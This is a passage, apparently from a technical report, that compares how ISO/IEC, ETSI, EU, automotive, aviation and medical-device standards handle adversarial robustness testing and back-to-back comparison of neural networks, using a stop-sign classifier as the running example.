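The newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, deals only with AI. Its part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), is a 34-page technical specification published in November 2025. The software engineering committee, which wrote the 2020 report, prepared the specification with the AI committee.

Unlike the 2020 report, part 2 contains requirements, so a laboratory can claim to conform to it. The requirements emphasize process. Anyone who claims conformity must follow two general software testing standards, one on test processes and one on test documentation. Part 2 also draws on the general standard on test design techniques but does not make it binding.

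The tester chooses techniques based on the risks of the particular system. For a sign classifier, one risk might be that somebody puts stickers on a sign, which would call for adversarial attacks. Another might be that converting the model to run on the car's computer changes its answers, which would call for back-to-back testing. This is sensible, but two laboratories that judge the risks differently can run different tests on the same classifier and both conform.

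Both techniques had their own headings in 2020, but neither does in the contents list of part 2, which uses broader headings such as "Specialist AI model test types" and "Common test design techniques". ISO/IEC sells the specification for 159 Swiss francs. A free alternative is the syllabus on AI testing from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers. The current version of the syllabus dates from April 2026.

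Three companion parts are in development. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. ISO/IEC sent the first draft of Part 3 back to the committee in October 2025. The second version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was still a draft in August 2026.

Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail. It is meant for any kind of AI system, so it could apply to a sign classifier. Part 8 concerns generative systems that turn one text into another. In June 2026, ISO listed both as approved work items, an early stage at which a working group drafts the document.

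### Proof and statistics in the 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), is an international standard on formal methods, which prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from tests on data.

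Part 2 describes four properties that a tester can try to prove, and part 3 reuses them:

| Property | Meaning | Example for a sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same under a given change to the input | The label remains "stop" when the picture gets darker |
| Sensitivity | The output may change, but only within a limit | The probability of "stop" falls by less than 0.1 |
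| Relevance | The parts of the input that influence the output make sense to a person | The model relies on the sign, not on the sky behind it |
| Reachability | A system that acts on the outputs can or cannot enter a certain state | The car never crosses the stop line without stopping |

Most adversarial attacks test stability. Reachability comes closest to what matters on the road, but the tester has to examine whole sequences of pictures and actions, as in the driving simulations by Wang and colleagues. The draft of part 3 warns that a sample of sequences can easily miss the dangerous ones, and it advises using statistical methods for reachability only when the network has few possible outputs.

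Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is still a draft, and its wording may change before publication. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the record at ISO/IEC's Serbian member body, and ISO still listed it as under development in June.

### Thresholds in the draft of part 3

The draft requires developers to define and document their robustness objectives at the start of a project. They must specify the changes the network should withstand, such as fog or sensor noise, and should describe how strong these changes can be. They must also set and justify passing thresholds.

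This is stricter than ETSI's advice to have a goal before testing, but developers who set no threshold at the start may set one during development, after they have measured the network's baseline performance. A developer who knows that the network loses 8 percentage points of accuracy in fog could then set the maximum permitted loss at 10 points. The draft requires a written justification, so an assessor could at least question the choice.

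Test data have to represent the conditions of use, and their content should be independent of the training data as far as practical. Wherever possible, the tester has to examine each disturbance separately and then in meaningful combinations. The shifting and scaling tests by Berghoff and colleagues show why combinations matter.

The draft describes test sets made of minimal pairs, which isolate the effect of a disturbance. A pair could be two photographs of the same stop sign from the same spot, one with a sticker and one without. If the classifier misreads only the photograph with the sticker, the sticker is the likely cause of the error.

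For some measures, the draft gives a pass/fail rule. Under one such rule, a network passes if its performance drops by less than a threshold between normal and abnormal conditions. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, a classifier that falls from 99% to 92% accuracy in fog fails, while one that falls from 80% to 76% passes, even though it is less accurate both normally and in fog. A tester who uses this rule therefore also needs a minimum accuracy.

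Another rule passes the network in tests of a single disturbance if the share of failed tests is low enough. A third requires the estimated probability of a failure to stay below a critical level, and the tester can use rare-event methods such as splitting to make the estimate. All of these thresholds depend on the use and on existing good practice, so the draft gives no numbers for them.

ETSI's report includes the CLEVER score among the measures a tester can use to decide when to stop. The ISO/IEC draft describes a similar method, also based on extreme value theory, but recommends it for comparing networks and not as an absolute measure of robustness. The draft's advice is better, given the weaknesses of the CLEVER score described earlier.

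The draft's treatment of uncertainty is weaker. It suggests that a network is more robust when its entropy is low, meaning that it spreads little probability over other labels. For the scores 5, 3 and 1 in the earlier example, the entropy is 0.64 bits. If a developer multiplies every score by 100, the entropy drops almost to zero, but the network assigns the same labels and remains vulnerable to the same harmful changes. A tester who relied on entropy would rate the rescaled network as more robust.

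### What the draft has on the two techniques

The draft has no clause on comparing two separately built models. Its nearest equivalent to back-to-back testing is in the clause on deployment, which recommends using statistical methods to assess how a change of numerical precision or software affects the network, and to check that the network still meets its thresholds. Where applicable, the assessment has to consider changes in the arithmetic of each operation and in the order of calculations.

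However, the draft tells the tester to check against the thresholds but does not tell them to compare the two versions picture by picture. The quantised model in the earlier example would therefore pass a threshold based on overall accuracy, despite its changed labels. A developer relying on this clause should also compare the two versions directly, which takes little extra work because both have to run on the test pictures anyway.

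The clause on measuring adversarial robustness has two sentences. The first defines the measure as the share of inputs that the network gets wrong when each input can be changed by a limited amount. The second names methods for producing the change: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis". The last is a strange choice, since mechanistic interpretability normally means studying how a network's internal parts produce its output.

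The clause does not specify a norm or the number of steps or restarts. A laboratory could comply with it by using only the fast gradient sign method, even though that attack gave Mądry and colleagues a misleading result. The draft's general clauses help a little, because they still require the developer to describe the changes and justify the threshold.

The draft is also inconsistent about adversarial testing. It treats adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness, the ability to cope with unusual inputs within the intended use. But it also gives adversarial testing as an example of measuring a drop in performance, and its rule for such drops compares in-domain data with out-of-domain data. A laboratory would have to decide for itself which data to compare.

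The draft requires operators to keep testing the network after release. They must regularly collect representative data and retest the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning in use, they must test it on both the old and the new data. For a sign classifier, retesting could reveal that a country has introduced a new sign design.

### What a tester would still have to decide

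The table shows how much guidance each of these two texts would give a laboratory that relied only on them to test a converted sign classifier.

| Decision | ETSI TR 104 066 | Draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare the classifier with | Another system with the same function | Thresholds from earlier testing |
| Which differences count | Any difference | Those that break a threshold |
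| Which attacks to run | 20 to choose from, with ratings | Two standard attacks named as examples |
| How many steps an attack takes | A rule for one attack, without the pixel scale | No guidance |
| How large the budget is | One example from a research paper | The developer describes and justifies it |
| What counts as a pass | A goal set before testing | A documented and justified threshold |
| What to do after conversion | No guidance | Assess the effect of the new arithmetic and software |

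The draft and the ETSI text complement each other well on attacks, because the draft supplies the planning that ETSI leaves out. Together they cover differential testing less fully, and the laboratory would still need the research literature for the steps that ETSI leaves out.

If the draft becomes a standard in its present form, a laboratory can claim conformity with it, and a customer can require conformity in a contract. The claim would show that the laboratory set a threshold, justified it and tested against it, but not that the threshold was demanding or the attacks were strong, so the customer should ask for both.

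### Article 15 and the European drafts

In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must take measures against attacks that exploit the weaknesses of AI. Where appropriate, these measures must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

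The article does not prescribe a test, but a provider who has to show resistance to adversarial examples would almost have to run attacks. It doesn't mention differential testing, but it allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup systems.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the sign classifier in a car. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own EU legislation, and the Commission has to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

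CEN and CENELEC are preparing the standards that would add technical detail to the article. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft prEN 18282, contains cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. In May 2026 it went to the national members for enquiry, the stage at which they comment on a draft. A separate project, prEN 18229-5, covers robustness, and work on it restarted in August 2026.

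This division could complicate adversarial testing. The Act deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so attacks seem to belong in prEN 18282, while rain and dirt seem to belong in the robustness standard. A sticker on a stop sign could fall under either. If the two standards set different budgets or pass marks, a manufacturer may have to test the same sticker twice.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which gives the committees more time. Until the Official Journal lists a standard that covers Article 15, providers have to choose their own methods and justify them to the authorities. Products due on the market in 2028 may already be in development, so their makers will probably have to choose attacks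 and budgets before they know what the standards require.

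## How safety standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices use the two techniques

Safety standards specific to cars, aircraft and medical devices start from the harm a product could do, so a test of the product's model counts only if it supports a claim about that harm.

### From a missed stop sign to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which also records defeaters, or counterarguments that the developer has to answer or openly accept as remaining risks.

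For the sign classifier, the chain from hazard to argument could look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | For the missed stop sign |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car enters a junction without stopping and hits crossing traffic |
| Safety requirement on the car | It misses fewer than one stop sign in a million |
| Requirement on the model | It misses fewer than one in 100,000, because a map catches nine misses in ten |
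| Test | 300,000 independent signs without a miss, by the 3/n rule |
| Argument | The test signs represent the road, the map works when the camera fails, and the tested model is the one in the car |

A sceptical assessor could turn each of the three assumptions in the last row into a defeater. Back-to-back testing addresses the third. If the developers ran the 300,000 tests on the trained model, a close match between that model and the converted version in the car gives them a reason to apply the result to the converted version. Chen and colleagues call this kind of step a substitution, because it replaces one claim with an equivalent one. The two versions have to match very closely. If the conversion makes the model miss one stop sign in 10,000, the car misses ten times as many signs as the requirement allows.

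Comparing the model with a separately built one on unlabelled footage can reveal missed signs of a kind that nobody had thought to test. This supports the claim that the developers searched for unknown failures, but not the rate of one in 100,000, because both models may miss the same signs.

An adversarial test examines another defeater, the possibility that somebody could use a sticker to hide the sign from the camera. If the attack succeeds, the defeater remains, and the developers have to fix the model or show that the rest of the car can compensate. The map's nine-in-ten coverage may not help them much, because an attacker can pick a junction that the map omits. If the attack fails, the defeater is weaker, but only for the attacks and stickers tested.

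Evidence from cars in service can be misleading if the records are too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a monitor that can block a planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it makes two false alarms and misses two dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, the assessor has to guess how many were misses. They show that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The monitor's interventions are also hard to judge. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

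### Cars: faults and back-to-back comparison

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), where C3 means the driver can hardly prevent the harm. The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development and testing must be.

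The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the highest level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For any lower sum, the standard requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose a driverless car often meets stop signs, and missing one could kill someone. Severity is rated S3, exposure E4 and controllability C3, so the level is D. If a driver is watching and can normally brake in time, controllability drops to C2 and the level to C. If that car also spends nearly all its time on motorways, exposure might drop to E2 and the level to A. The same classifier can therefore fall under different levels in different cars. Exposure rates how often the car is in the situation, not how often the classifier fails in it.

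ISO 26262 requires evidence about individual pieces of software as well as the whole car. One of its methods is back-to-back comparison between model and code. The model here is an executable design, such as a block diagram that a computer can simulate, from which engineers or a tool produce the code. Where such a model exists, the commonly quoted tables from the standard's software part recommend this comparison at ASIL A and B and highly recommend it at C and D. A developer who omits a highly recommended method must justify leaving it out.

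The method is easy to apply to a neural network. Engineers compare the trained network with its converted version, as they would compare a design with its code. But agreement proves less for a neural network, because the only evidence that the trained network is right is its test results. Engineers derive an ordinary design from written requirements and can review it piece by piece, so code that matches the design meets requirements that somebody has checked.

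### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise from the limits of a function or from foreseeable misuse. For example, a classifier can miss a stop sign in low sun even when it works as its developers built it.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm show how an ISO 26262 analysis can underrate a hazard. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, it may offer the feature where the driver still has to steer. They rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the function gets no ASIL. Their SOTIF analysis gives the same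 ratings for severity and controllability but doesn't discount the hazard for low exposure. Since both ratings are above zero, the developer has to assess the remaining risk.

The developer also has to justify how much risk is acceptable. One argument is that the system is at least as good as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Another is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

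ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI model and the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 for conventional software, including software that prepares the model's input. They have to derive requirements on the AI from the requirements on the car, link each one to requirements on the data, and test the model both alone and inside the larger system. If they modify the AI system after release, it needs approval again before it goes back into use. Comparing it with the previous version would be useful evidence for that approval.

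Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine example requirements for the road-recognition software. The robustness requirement allows accuracy to fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by up to 5 metres, the camera image is moderately noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. Another requires at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the software's confidence that the car is on a suitable road drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

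The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the method, and the numbers don't fit together well. The software has to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each result counts as a classification, that rate produces 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows one. The researchers' example target for the whole feature is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so something else would have to prevent harm from 999 of every 1,000 errors. A developer can find such mismatches with simple arithmetic before testing starts.

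None of the nine requirements calls for a worst-case search, so a network could meet them all and still be as vulnerable to attack as the German sign models.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around the safety case. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it identifies adversarial weaknesses as a problem with neural networks and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. They add that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. Under UL 4600, the developer chooses the evidence and has to argue that it is enough. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular attack or a pass mark for road tests.

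### A battery estimator tested under ISO/PAS 8800

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 together to a network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. The most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the car may then overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

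One design puts a simple monitor without AI next to the network. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Developers can follow ISO 26262 for the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 for the network. If the monitor cannot catch every kind of failure, the network itself has to meet some safety requirements.

Skoglund and colleagues recommend adding tests designed for AI to the traditional ones. Their examples include gradient-based searches, statistical tests, and adding noise or other disturbances to the input. They don't list comparing two models as a test, but they do include comparing redundant models or inputs among the safety mechanisms an assessor should check.

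The network reads voltage, current and temperature, each stored as a 64-bit number and scaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers simulated a broken sensor or memory cell by fixing one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They then measured how far the network's estimates moved from those for the undamaged data. They tested 62 bits of each input at both values, for a total of 372 cases.

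Errors in the voltage changed the estimates most, followed by errors in the current and then the temperature. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature data changed more than the other inputs, but the temperature errors changed the estimates least. The size of a change in the data was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the estimates.

The effect of a fault also depended on how full the battery was. When one bit of the scaled voltage was stuck at 1, the fault had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test that covered only a full battery would have missed it. That bit is already 1 in any number between 0.5 and 1, so the fault changes the value only when the scaled voltage drops below 0.5. For example, 0.4 becomes 1.6. A check that rejects values above 1 would catch this error, but many bits, if stuck at 0, turn the reading into a number close to zero, which is within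 the permitted range.

These results show that the network needs protection against faulty inputs, but they are weak evidence about the main hazard, overcharging. Only an estimate that is too low leads to overcharging, and Skoglund and colleagues measured absolute and squared differences, which are the same for high and low estimates. They set no limit for an acceptable deviation. They also compared the network's estimates with its own estimates from clean data, not with the true charge, so their results would not reveal an error that the network makes with clean data.

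The monitor also needs testing, which the researchers leave to later work. In their general design, the monitor and the network receive the same input signals. A stuck voltage reading, the fault that disturbed the network most, could therefore cause errors in both.

### Aircraft: the trained model as a specification

For aircraft, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard to be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the American aviation authority. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*,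 still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before release and don't change in service. Aviation grades systems from level A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. Developers may not use the draft for levels A or B, which excludes any network whose error could bring down an airliner.

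The draft separates the trained model from its implementation more clearly than the car standards do. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the two halves of the process. In the first, developers train the model and verify it in the training software. They then write a model description, which sets out every operation and how the operations connect but omits anything needed only for training. In the second, engineers use this description to build the version for the aircraft's computer and verify that it reproduces the trained model.

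This largely removes the oracle problem from the second half, because the trained model supplies an expected output for any picture.

The two versions don't have to give identical results. The aim is "semantics preservation", and Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a precise meaning for it. Let M be a measure of error that must stay below a limit R. The trained model has to beat the limit by a margin g, and the implementation may differ from the trained model by at most ε:

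M(trained) ≤ R − g and largest difference ≤ ε ⟹ M(implemented) ≤ R

Suppose a model estimates the distance to a runway, and its largest permitted error is 5 metres. If the trained model's largest error on the test data is 4.2 metres, the implementation's output may differ from the trained model's by up to 0.8 metres. If the trained model's largest error is already 5 metres, the two outputs must match exactly.

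For a classifier, the margin depends on how many labels the differences could change. Suppose the requirement is 98% accuracy on 10,000 pictures and the trained model reaches 98.6%. Each score may move by up to 0.02, so only pictures whose two highest scores are within 0.04 of each other can change label. If the trained model labels 45 such pictures correctly, accuracy can't fall below 98.15%, and the implementation passes without anyone repeating the whole verification. But all 45 could be pictures of the same rare object, so the designer would need a separate limit for that object.

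Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for the model description. The loosest gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number formats and what happens when a number gets too large, and the third fixes the order of every calculation. The strictest also assigns calculations to parts of the chip and requires results to match to the last bit. More detail takes more work but leaves smaller differences, so the trained model needs less margin.

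Engineers could instead repeat every test on the implemented version, or reconstruct exactly how the training software calculates and copy it. Valot and colleagues consider the second approach very costly, and the copy would match only one version of software that changes regularly. Their own method checks the errors only on a test set, so a picture outside that set could still produce a larger difference.

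### EASA's rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 15. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

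EASA also publishes guidance in a concept paper. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue, which adds systems that operate with a remote human user or none at all. Comments closed on 12 August. Like the industry draft, EASA's earlier guidance treats implementing the trained model and verifying the result as separate steps.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence that an AI system performs its function safely, and wants a clear link from that evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper mentions cyber threats when it discusses monitoring systems in service. It does not specify an attack, an attack budget or a pass mark.

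According to the same paper, an AI-based tool may be exempt from formal qualification only if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a developer who uses differential testing and lets the second model pass or fail test results on its own would have to qualify that model as well. Having a person review the disagreements would not be enough, because nobody would have checked the cases where the models agree.

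### Medical devices and general functional safety

Medical regulators put more weight on clinical performance than on particular software tests. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The guidance lists model evasion, the use of deliberately altered inputs, as a cybersecurity threat alongside data poisoning. A maker of software that classifies skin lesions would therefore address adversarial images mainly in the security section of its FDA application.

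Differential testing fits best into the FDA's predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes how it intends to modify the model, how it will test each modification and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For a retrained lesion classifier, the plan could require measuring overall accuracy and counting, for each disease, the cases that the old model diagnosed correctly and the new one gets wrong.

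Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This comparison differs from differential testing because equivalence depends on intended use, technology, safety and effectiveness, and two equivalent devices can still give different results for the same patient.

IEC 62304, the international standard on the life cycle of medical software, sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause. It requires verification but leaves the choice of test technique largely to the manufacturer. IEC 81001-5-1 covers the security of health software, including penetration testing. IEC has also been working on IEC 63450, a document on the technical verification and validation of AI-enabled medical devices.

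ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether developers can apply existing functional safety standards in full, can cover the gaps with additional methods, or can do neither. A traffic-sign network most plausibly belongs in the second class, where robustness tests and comparisons could serve as additional methods. TR 5469 also discusses resilience to malicious inputs, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. The TS 22440 series is meant to turn the report's ideas into requirements, guidance and worked examples.

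### What the industries require

The table compares how firmly the main documents call for each technique.

| Document | Comparing the model with its implementation | Adversarial attacks | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Recommended at ASIL A and B, highly recommended at C and D | Outside its focus on faults | Developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Builds on ISO 26262 | Recommends robustness testing | Developer |
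| UL 4600 | Developer chooses the evidence | Identifies the weakness | Developer, in the safety case |
| Draft ED-324 | Required, within an error margin | Leaves out information security | Developer, guided by the aircraft's safety assessment |
| EASA's framework | Separate steps for implementation and verification | Includes robustness testing, names no attack | Applicant, subject to EASA's approval |
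| FDA guidance | Possible within a change control plan | Mentions them as a security threat | Manufacturer, subject to the FDA's review |

The aviation documents have the firmest requirement that the implemented model agree with the trained one. None of the documents requires a specific adversarial attack. This difference is understandable, because the trained model provides a clear reference for comparison, and engineers have long made similar comparisons with ordinary software. The result of an attack depends on the budget and the tester's skill, so a requirement only to run one would be easy to meet with a weak attack.

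Developers propose the thresholds in all three industries, but outside scrutiny differs. An aviation authority or the FDA can reject a threshold before the product enters service. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, so outsiders might not examine the threshold until something goes wrong. European authorities, by contrast, approve car models before sale.

### Do attacks belong in safety or in security standards?

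Car makers have a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), and engineers disagree about whether that standard or the safety standards should cover adversarial stickers.

One argument for leaving attacks to security standards is that exposure ratings, as described earlier, don't suit an attacker who can choose where to strike. Security analysts instead rate how feasible an attack is. They are used to revising their ratings whenever someone publishes a new attack method, whereas a safety standard can take years to change. A clear boundary between safety and security also saves developers from doing the same work under two standards.

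Several standards bodies separate security from safety. SAE International and EUROCAE left information security out of the first issue of their aviation standard and set up a subgroup to study it. The draft European standard prEN 18282 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. According to its public summary, on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a countermeasure is adequate. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists differential testing under security, although the technique finds ordinary faults just as well.

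The argument for including attacks in safety standards is that a crash does the same harm whether its cause is accidental or deliberate. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that the same sensitivity to small changes causes accidental failures and makes attacks possible, and that neither safety analysis nor security analysis fully covers it alone. Their joint procedure treats misclassification of a crafted input as a hazard with its own safety goal in the safety analysis, and as a threat in the security analysis. They rate the hazard as uncontrollable in highly automated cars because no driver is ready to take over.

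The usual security measures also do little against a sticker on a road sign. Encryption and access control protect the car's computers and networks, which the attacker never touches. The camera works and the software is genuine, but the sign is hard for the neural network to read. Within the car, this resembles the hazards covered by ISO 21448 much more than a break-in.

The safety side has the better argument about stickers, shadows and anything else that can appear in front of the camera. Developers have to test such changes anyway, since some occur without an attacker. The security side is right about attacks that need access to the car or its supply chain, such as data poisoning, which Pavlitska and colleagues rate as easier to carry out than the sticker attack. Safety tests on the finished model may never include the pictures that a poisoned network has learned to misread, so developers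 also have to protect the training data.

If the work is strictly divided, each team may assume the other has tested the sticker. The two teams could share one set of tests. The security analysts would choose the attacker's abilities and the budget, the safety engineers would work out what the car does with each wrong label, and both would cite the same results. In aviation, the split may leave a gap for a while. EUROCAE's report on information security for AI is also still a draft, targeted for 31 December 2026, and it will assess concerns rather than set requirements.
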